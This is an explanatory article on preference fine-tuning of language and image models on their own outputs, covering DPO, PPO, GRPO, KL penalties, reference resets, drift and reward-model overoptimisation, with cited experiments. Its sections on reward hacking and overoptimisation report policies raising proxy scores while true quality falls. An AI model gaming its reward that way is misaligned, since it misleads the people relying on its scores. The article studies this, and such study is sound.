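# Online and continual preference fine-tuning on a model's own outputs: drift, forgetting and collapse

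## How a model is trained on preferences over its own outputs

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, using judgements about which of several outputs is better. In language models, it comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It usually also follows a stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers use preference fine-tuning because people can often recognise a tactful or clear answer even when they cannot write a formula for one.

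*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the modern method to a 2017 experiment in which people compared short clips of agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the standard recipe for language models. Its developers collected human comparisons, trained a second model to predict them, and then used the second model to score the language model's answers to about 31,000 prompts. Lambert reports that the leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds.

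### One turn of the loop

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue" and the model writes four answers. They differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. Each complete answer is called a rollout. A judge then assesses the four rollouts. The judge may be a person, another language model or, for a maths problem, a program that checks the final result. The training code turns the assessment into either a number for each rollout (a reward) or a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. An optimiser then changes the model's weights to make better answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch.

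*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version of this recipe, in which the highest-scoring of K answers becomes the "chosen" half of a pair and the lowest-scoring becomes the "rejected" half. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, built pairs this way for everyday chat requests, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For maths problems, they drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random. If the answers to a problem were all correct or all wrong, they couldn't form a pair, so they skipped the problem for that step. The problems the model learns from therefore depend on its current ability and change during training, whereas the dataset in ordinary supervised learning is fixed.

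Reinforcement learning supplies the word for the model in this role. A policy is a probability distribution over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$, and for text it is a product over tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definition to image generators, where $x$ is a caption and $y$ is a picture. The starting policy is $\pi_0$, and $\pi_k$ is the policy after round $k$.

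Human judgements are slow and expensive, so most loops use a reward model, which learns from human preference pairs to score outputs in a person's place. The usual assumption linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

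A gap of 1 between two scores means that the higher-scoring answer is predicted to win 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding 10 to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 on its own does not measure quality. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the data cannot identify a single reward function until someone fixes the score of a reference answer.

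### Reward minus a penalty for moving

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it learned from a limited set of examples. If the optimiser chased its score without restraint, the policy could move to strange outputs that happen to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the policy as it stood before preference training:

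$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the KL divergence, here averaged over the training prompts. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence equals zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The constant $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat.

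This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation in Lambert's book is short. Both terms are averages over outputs from $\pi$, so they merge into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Apart from a constant, that quantity is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and the distribution one gets by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy must be

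$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, B's weight becomes $0.2\times e^{2}\approx 1.48$ while A's stays at 0.8, so after rescaling, the best policy gives B about 65% of the time. Its average reward is 0.65, its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.47 nats, and its objective is 0.41. The reference model scores 0.20, since it has an average reward of 0.20 and no penalty. A policy that always gives B has an average reward of 1, but its divergence of 1.61 nats reduces the objective to 0.195, slightly worse than not training. The best policy depends strongly on $\beta$. It gives B only 29% of the time at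 $\beta=2$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

The same example shows why the direction of the divergence matters. Measured from the always-B policy to the reference, it is 1.61 nats. Measured the other way it is infinite, because the reference model sometimes gives an answer that the new policy never gives. The penalty in the objective uses the finite version, so it lets a policy abandon answers at a limited cost. (Names for the two directions vary. Zeng and colleagues call this one "forward", and many other writers call it "reverse".)

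Real models have far more than two possible answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ answers of 100 tokens, too many to sum over to compute $Z(x)$. The training methods below move the model towards $\pi^*$ without computing that sum.

### DPO, PPO and GRPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which removes $Z(x)$ by algebra. Rearranging the equation for $\pi^*$ gives an answer's reward as the sum of two terms. The first is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under $\pi^*$ to its probability under the reference model. The second is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt.

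Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human preference written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed preferences, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

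averaged over pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Each step pushes the chosen answer up relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Offline, DPO needs no separate reward model. Online DPO uses the same loss on fresh pairs from the current model, so it needs a judge again.

In the two-answer example, if people choose B over A 73% of the time, as a reward gap of 1 implies, the loss is lowest at the 65% policy worked out above. But if a reward model labels the pairs by always picking the answer with the higher score, B wins every time, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. Lambert describes DPO as stepping to the solution that $\beta$ sets. That holds when the labels are as noisy as the Bradley–Terry model implies. Best-against-worst pairs from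 a fixed reward model lack that noise, so how close the policy stays to its reference depends largely on the learning rate and the length of training.

DPO also constrains only the gap between the probabilities of two answers. As Lambert notes, training often lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's more, and the lost probability must go to outputs that appeared in no pair. Researchers have suggested that this is partly why fresh samples help, because if the policy starts producing those outputs, the judge can evaluate them.

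PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works from rewards instead of pairs. For each token in a batch of rollouts, it estimates how much better the outcome was than a second network, the value function, had predicted. It then makes tokens that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. To limit any one batch's influence, PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model generated it, and stops pushing once the ratio of the two has moved from 1 by more than a set fraction. If that fraction is 20%, a token that began at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push upwards after 0.12.

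GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping and drops the value function. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer scores +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. The original version also divides these scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all four answers earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

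### When the new outputs are generated

Data is on-policy when the current weights generated it, and off-policy when an earlier version of the model or some other source did. The derivations of all the methods above except DPO assume on-policy data. Lambert observes that in practice most run slightly off-policy, because doing several updates on one batch saves computing time, and the weights change after the first update.

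Training systems usually keep two copies of the model, one that generates outputs and one that learns, and periodically copy the learner's weights to the generator. Lanchantin and colleagues define the main training regimes by the synchronisation interval $S$, the number of updates between these weight copies.

In offline training the generator never refreshes ($S=\infty$). All the outputs exist before the first update, and a different model may have written them. Iterative training generates answers for a whole dataset, trains on all of them, then repeats with the improved model, so $S$ is the number of updates in a full pass. Semi-online training refreshes the generator much more often; Lanchantin and colleagues tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100. In fully online training $S=1$, and the latest weights generate every batch. Their semi-online and online runs performed similarly, and both did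 much better than offline DPO.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that as a policy trains on offline pairs, it comes to write text that looks nothing like them, and the loss keeps correcting mistakes the model no longer makes. Staleness measures this mismatch as the number of updates between the version of the model that generated a sample and the version being trained on it. With a refresh every $S=10$ updates and a new batch for each update, staleness rises from 0 just after a refresh to 9 just before the next.

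Winata and colleagues call a method "online" if it collects new examples during training, and "on-policy" if the policy that generates the examples is also the one being trained. A semi-online run is therefore online throughout but on-policy only immediately after each refresh. Some authors use "on-policy" more loosely. The Tülu 3 project, for example, applied it to preference data in which the model being trained wrote only some of the answers and a pool of other models wrote the rest.

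### Streams and changing preferences

All of these regimes can run on a fixed list of prompts with a judge that never changes. In a streaming regime, the list of prompts is no longer fixed. *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues, 2024) defines a data stream as a potentially infinite ordered sequence whose items reach the model one at a time. Nobody can shuffle the stream or go through it twice, and training has no natural stopping point.

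*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines continual learning as training on a sequence of tasks while maintaining performance on the earlier ones. It uses "continual alignment" for cases where the preferences or safety rules themselves change. *LifeAlign*, a 2025 paper on aligning models over long periods, observes that standard preference training methods generally assume static preferences. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes new domains from changes in the facts relevant to a task that stays the same.

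*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that bring in new kinds of input from changes that alter the right answer to an old one. The distinction determines what the model should keep. If a cooking assistant starts to receive questions about tax, it should learn about tax without forgetting how to cook. If its users used to like long answers and now want short ones, it should drop the old preference. Cossu and colleagues therefore consider forgetting desirable when new data contradicts old. They call both kinds of change "concept drift", which is a property of the data. A policy can also drift when the data source stays the same, because training keeps updating it.

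### Six different failures

Writers on these loops often use "collapse" for several outcomes with different causes, and other terms overlap too. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "reward hacking" for a policy that earns high reward without meeting the real goal, which is close to overoptimisation as the term is used below. It uses "alignment tax" for a loss of performance that comes with better alignment, which can include forgetting.

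| Term | What happens | A symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The policy's output distribution moves away from an earlier one, whether or not quality suffers. | KL divergence from $\pi_0$, on a fixed set of prompts, rises from round to round. |
| Overoptimisation | Reward-model scores rise while true quality stalls or falls. | The reward curve climbs while human raters stop preferring the newer model. |
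| Catastrophic forgetting | Training on something new destroys earlier abilities. | The score on an old test, such as translation, drops sharply. |
| Diversity loss | The range of outputs for a single prompt narrows. | Fifty samples for one prompt come out nearly the same. |
| Model collapse | Each model generation learns from the previous one's output and loses the original data distribution, rare cases first. | Unusual words or image subjects disappear over successive generations while common ones remain. |
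| Training collapse | Reward falls abruptly and severely during a run. | The reward curve plunges within a small number of updates. |

A model can drift without having any of the other five problems. Suppose a publisher trains a model to write recipes, and the judges are professional cooks who like metric units and short steps. After fifty rounds, almost every recipe differs from what $\pi_0$ would have written, and the KL divergence is large. But the cooks prefer the new recipes in blind tests, and the model translates French as well as before. When asked for lentil soup fifty times, it gives fifty different recipes, some with the same odd ingredients as before training. The reward curve never dipped.

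Suppose that one cumin-heavy soup beats all the others, and the model learns to give it every time. The cooks, who see one recipe per request, are as pleased as ever, and the model's French is intact. The model has lost diversity without overoptimisation or forgetting. It has also drifted somewhat, since narrowing a distribution changes it. But the KL penalty can miss some kinds of damage. It covers only the training prompts, which are all about food, so the model could lose its French entirely while the measured divergence stayed small.

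## Distribution drift: how repeated updates move the model

Any measurement of drift depends on which earlier version of the model serves as the baseline. The distance from the starting model after round $k$ is

$$D_k=\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

and the movement between rounds is

$$d_k=\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{k-1}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

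A run can keep every $d_k$ small and still finish a long way from $\pi_0$.

The training data drifts too, because in an online loop the model writes it. If each pair consists of two independent answers to the same prompt, and the prompts and the judge stay the same, the KL divergence between one round's pairs and the previous round's is exactly twice the KL divergence between the two policies. In practice the mix of prompts in the training data also changes, since a maths problem yields a pair only when the sampled answers include both a right one and a wrong one. With four answers per problem, a model that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of producing a usable pair, but at a 95% success rate the chance falls to 18.5%. Easy problems therefore fade out of the training data as the model improves, even if the list of prompts stays the same.

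### Why a trained model has to move

Preference fine-tuning is meant to cause some drift, since a model that stayed at $\pi_0$ would have learned nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes KL-penalised training as tilting the reference model towards high-reward answers.

In the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$, the best policy was 0.47 nats from its reference, so a run with zero drift would have failed to find it. Developers need to know whether anything limits the drift over many rounds, which depends on what happens to the reference model.

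### How rounds compound

Suppose that training solves each round exactly. The first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. Now make $\pi_1$ the new reference, keep the same reward, and solve again:

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\exp(r/\beta)\propto\pi_0\exp(2r/\beta)$$

Each further round adds another $r/\beta$ to the exponent, and the normalising constants don't affect the proportions. After $k$ rounds,

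$$\pi_k\propto\pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta/k}\Big)$$

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the solution to a single round with penalty $\beta/k$. So ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ aim at the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.01$.

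Suppose two answers, A and B, start at 50:50. If B's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta=1$, each round multiplies the odds of B by $e\approx2.72$.

| Round | Probability of B | KL from $\pi_0$ (nats) | KL from previous round (nats) | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 | 39% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.328 | 0.067 | 21% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.502 | 0.031 | 9% |
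| 4 | 98.2% | 0.603 | 0.012 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.653 | 0.005 | 1.3% |

With a fixed reference, every round has the same solution, so B stays at 73.1% however long the loop runs.

The KL divergence from the starting model keeps growing while the change per round shrinks, so an engineer who watched only the change per round would think the run was stabilizing. Adding up those changes would also understate the drift, because KL divergences don't add like lengths. The five steps total 0.226 nats, about a third of the divergence between the starting model and the model after round 5. The last column shows one reason real training may fall short of the exact solution. The model learns nothing from a pair containing the same answer twice, and by round 5 only about one pair in 75 contains both answers.

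The derivation also assumes that the reward never changes. If round $i$ uses reward $r_i$, the result becomes

$$\pi_k\propto\pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_k}{\beta}\Big)$$

so an updated reference carries every past judgement forward. Suppose that users reward long answers for five rounds and then reward short ones equally strongly. The model needs five more rounds just to get back to where it began. With a fixed reference only the current reward counts, and one exact round completes the switch.

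Errors in the reward add up in the same way. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on merging models between rounds of DPO, warns that noisy preferences can bias one round's model, which then becomes the reference and passes the bias into the next round's objective. The sum above suggests that this is most serious when the same error recurs in every round, such as a judge's bias toward long answers, because the error then grows in proportion to $k$, as the useful signal does. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows roughly with the square root of $k$.

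### Is a moving reference just a weaker penalty?

If the formula fully described the effect of resets, a developer could get the same effect by lowering $\beta$ instead. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with Pythia 1B, a small language model, on the task of summarising Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the preference pairs from which they trained a second reward model, and the policy trained only on the second model's scores.

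One run used $\beta=0.3$ and replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 updates. Another kept the original reference and used $\beta=0.06$. After 1,200 updates, the two had similar scores from the training reward model, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold score. A third setup kept the reference fixed and lowered $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which has the same exact solution as the resets at every stage. It did better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than the resets.

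The path the policy takes during training therefore matters, as well as where it ends up. The researchers argue that late in each round, after the reward has stopped rising, the policy settles into a region where small weight changes have little effect and the reward model is more accurate. Their measurements on Pythia 1B fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

The benefit varied widely. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries, as scored by the gold model, from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, but left Qwen 2.5 1.5B almost unchanged (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). On a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, an ordinary KL penalty beat resets at two of three model sizes. Updating the reference gave little benefit in offline DPO.

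### Testing the advice to keep the reference fixed

Maths experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues cast doubt on the usual view that a static reference model makes training stable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises that view, which also holds that a static reference makes the model somewhat less adaptable. In their standard online DPO runs on maths, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference whenever they refreshed the generator. When they left the reference fixed, the model's answers became much more likely to shrink drastically, and the shrinkage went with lower reward on held-out problems. Faster training also raised the risk of shrinkage.

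They traced the shortening of answers to the data. Early in training, the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so the preference pairs favoured brevity, and unstable runs shortened answers too far. In stable runs, answers gradually lengthened. This explains why answers shrank, but not why updating the reference model helped.

With $S=1$, copying the weights at every refresh makes the reference identical to the policy at the start of each update. Both log-ratios in the DPO loss are then zero, every pair gets equal weight, and nothing pulls the model back towards an earlier version. The learning rate and the cap on gradient size limit how far each update moves the model. Trained this way, the model improved from 47.4% to 58.7% on the Math500 benchmark.

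For everyday chat requests, the same team kept the reference fixed, and answers grew longer because the reward model favoured length. They also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for chat and 0.1 for maths, and different optimiser settings, so differences between the chat and maths results can't be attributed to the task alone.

A long training run at NVIDIA is a second piece of evidence against keeping the reference permanently fixed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of GRPO training on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.0001. As training went on, the penalty could come to dominate the loss, and the updates shrank. The team responded with hard resets, copying the current policy into the reference and clearing the optimiser's stored state.

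They divided training into eight runs and reset the reference model and optimiser mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The first run ended in instability. After a reset, the second continued with the same set-up and its scores rose again. This is their cleanest comparison, but the reference model and optimiser were reset together, so their effects can't be separated. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as doubling the number of answers per prompt.

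In a small experiment, *ADPO* (2025) compared a frozen reference with one updated every five epochs, using networks with hidden layers 128 units wide. The updated reference did better in three of four noisy settings, by 5–11%, but the frozen one did slightly better when the test data differed from the training data.

### Slower and faster anchors

A developer can also update the reference gradually instead of freezing it or replacing it outright. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposed both periodic replacement and a "soft" update, which blends a fraction of the current weights into the reference. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) used a moving average of the weights as the reference when training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model online, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) did the same for reinforcement learning more generally.

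Updating the anchor as a moving average slows the compounding of drift but doesn't limit the total. If the anchor moves 1% of the way to the policy at each update, 100 updates produce as much drift as one full reset. This calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that averaging weights has the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, and that the policy always reaches the best solution for its current anchor.

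*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) is at the fast end, anchoring the penalty at the policy that generated the data. The optimal policy has the usual form, with the generating policy in place of the reference. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the policy that generated each sample, but not its total distance from $\pi_0$ once newer policies generate the data.

A fixed reference caps how much reward the policy can gain before the penalty cancels further progress, and it requires keeping a second model available to compute its probabilities. Zhang's method needs only the probabilities recorded when the samples were generated. Periodic resets remove the cap, but $\beta$ then no longer determines how far the model can move overall, and any damage to the policy carries over into the reference. Resets can also make training slow. Ackermann and colleagues got better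 results from longer rounds, but found 400 updates per round too slow and settled on 200.

### Reference updates in image generators

Inherited damage is easiest to see in diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to make an image. During training they learn to predict the noise mixed into an image. The diffusion version of DPO compares the model's prediction error with the reference model's, and favours a larger reduction in error on the preferred image than on the rejected one. A model can meet this objective even if its error rises on both images, as long as it rises more on the rejected one.

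Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, replaced the reference model every 32 updates while training Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each replacement built the latest errors into the reference, which moved steadily away from the original model. Prediction errors grew and the images got worse.

Their remedy was to use a few training images to estimate how far the reference had diverged from the original model, and to stop updating the reference once the estimate reached a threshold. The table gives PickScore, an automatic rating trained on people's choices between images.

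| Training method | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 21.36 |
| Fixed reference, $\beta$ cut from 5,000 to 1,000 | 21.26 |
| Fixed reference, learning rate raised fivefold | 19.75 |
| Updated reference, returned to the original model at the threshold | 21.50 |
| Updated reference, frozen at the threshold | 21.88 |

Also changing how training weights the denoising steps brought the last figure to 21.93. As in the Reddit experiment, weakening the penalty worked less well than moving the reference. However, Kang and colleagues used an existing collection of preference pairs, so their model was never trained on its own pictures as they deteriorated.

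Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, trained image generators on fresh samples and kept the reference frozen. ("Drifting" in the title refers to a method for computing updates.) Removing the reference made little difference. PickScore rose from 23.49 to 23.55, and a measure of how well images matched their prompts fell from 26.22 to 25.88. The experiments didn't include a moving reference. On this evidence, a frozen reference does little harm in one-step image generators, but it may not protect against much.

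### When the data depends on the policy

In online DPO, the model's weights determine which answers appear in each new batch. Implementations usually compute the DPO gradient as if the sampled pairs had come from an outside source, so the gradient omits the weights' effect on sampling.

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, argued that most online methods of the time had this gap, and formulated the problem as an optimization with two levels. The outer level fits the reward function that best explains people's preferences, and the inner level finds the best policy for that reward, with the usual KL penalty. The levels depend on each other because the inner policy generates the answers that people compare at the outer level. Solving this directly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for models with billions of parameters.

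DPO's link between rewards and policies allowed Ding and colleagues to merge the two levels. Write $F_\theta$ for the logarithm of the probability that the model, through its DPO reward, assigns to the observed preference. The objective is the average of $F_\theta$ over pairs that the model itself generates, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[F_\theta\,\nabla\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

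The left-hand average is the ordinary DPO gradient. The right-hand one accounts for the effect of the weights on the sampling, and has the same form as a reinforcement learning update with $F_\theta$ as the reward. (PPO and GRPO already differentiate through the sampling of answers, so the omission mainly concerns online DPO and the refitting of reward models.)

$F_\theta$ is always negative and comes closest to zero when the model ranks a pair correctly and confidently, so the extra term favours generating such pairs. Ding and colleagues interpret this as exploration, since very different answers are easier to tell apart. The term also lets the model improve its objective by avoiding hard comparisons instead of learning from them.

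In experiments with Llama 3 8B, the win rate against a dataset's preferred answers rose from 39.1% with DPO to 50.4% with a variant in which the model wrote and labelled some of its own pairs. The DPO baseline used only the fixed dataset, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the variant's extra gradient term and how much from fresh samples. In tests on a smaller model, the same variant could become unstable when the model's own pairs made up more than 30% of the data or when the extra gradient term had too much weight.

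### What the KL divergence leaves out

Even an accurate KL measurement doesn't identify what changed. In the example that began at 50:50, a policy that gives the worse answer 73.1% of the time is exactly as far from $\pi_0$ as one that gives the better answer 73.1% of the time. In a realistic setting, Ackermann and colleagues found that, at the same KL divergence from the starting model, policies trained with resets earned higher gold scores than those trained with a fixed reference.

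The size of the KL divergence also doesn't show how important a change is. If a medical assistant that used to open 10% of its answers with "Certainly!" now opens all of them that way, and nothing else changes, the divergence increases by $\ln 10\approx2.30$ nats. If instead its probability of recommending a dangerous dose rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence increases by about 0.006 nats, nearly 400 times less. KL divergence can help to predict forgetting, but someone still has to read the answers to find out which of these changes has happened.

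Resetting the reference can hide drift. Training software often records the policy's divergence from the current reference, which falls to zero whenever the reference is reset to the current policy. The logged divergence can therefore stay small while the model moves steadily away from $\pi_0$. Detecting this requires keeping the original weights and separately measuring divergence from them.

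## When the reward model falls behind the model it judges

A reward model is trained on preference pairs made up of outputs from an earlier version of the policy. As the policy drifts, it produces outputs unlike any in those pairs, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable, some too high and others too low. Training raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, so the policy moves towards the overrated ones, and the underrated ones rarely matter.

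Suppose a starting model's answers run from 100 to 200 words, and quality rises by one point for each extra 100 words. A reward model could learn the rule "one point per 100 words" and rank every pair of these answers correctly. But suppose quality rises at this rate only up to 300 words, after which readers lose patience and it falls by one point per 100 words. If the policy starts writing 500-word answers, the reward model will give them a score of 5 when their true quality is 1. It will also always prefer a 500-word answer to a 400-word one, even though the longer answer is worse. A handful of labels on the longer answers would expose this mistake, while ten thousand more on answers of the original length would not.

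In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue formally that training with unlimited labels on the starting model's outputs finds the reward model that best fits human preferences on those outputs. Unless the reward model can represent the preferences exactly, a different one will generally fit best on a later policy's outputs.

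### Early measurements

The obvious remedy is to keep collecting labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the purpose was to make the reward model more reliable on high-scoring answers, of which it had seen too few. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

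Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem that such updates are meant to solve. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they introduced the gold-model method described earlier. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

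The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, and the formula returns to zero at $e\,d^*$. Because the KL divergence is $d^2$, the whole gain has gone by about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

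Random error in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores would partly select for positive noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

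They also used the formula to predict what repeated rounds would achieve. Suppose that each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$ with a new reward model, and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same. The gains add up to

$$R_k(d)=k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

This curve peaks at $k$ times the distance and $k$ times the height, so four rounds would quadruple the best attainable gain. Gao and colleagues expected this prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds. The prediction also assumes that the distances $d$ add up from round to round, which is only roughly true. In the earlier example that began at 50:50, the square roots of the five per-round divergences sum to 0.95, but the square root of the divergence after round 5 is 0.81.

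Methods that do without a reward model also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and found a good fit.

More labels allow a policy to move further before its true quality suffers, but the allowance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which rewards follow a normal distribution:

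$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the fraction of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Divergence beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ brings no further guaranteed benefit, and increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this threshold by only about 6 nats. Over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

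The policy in these experiments never changed, since the reward model only chose among the policy's answers or reweighted them. The theorem also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to decide which pairs to label. A training loop breaks that assumption because earlier rewards shaped the outputs being labelled. Fresh labels may therefore help more than the bound implies.

### Four rounds with new reward models

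Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of reward-model and policy training. They used a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. They trained a new reward model on these preferences, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every set-up, and tested each policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.

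The KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02. With such a weak penalty, the first-round policy overoptimised badly. Its gold score rose at first, then fell steeply beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative.

Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model in later rounds on the newest pairs alone, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. In this comparison, they restarted the policy each round from the supervised model, which was trained to imitate example answers. Using all the data gave the highest gold scores, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200 nats, and sampling did slightly better than using only the newest pairs. With all three methods, the fourth-round policy kept a positive gold score even at high divergence.

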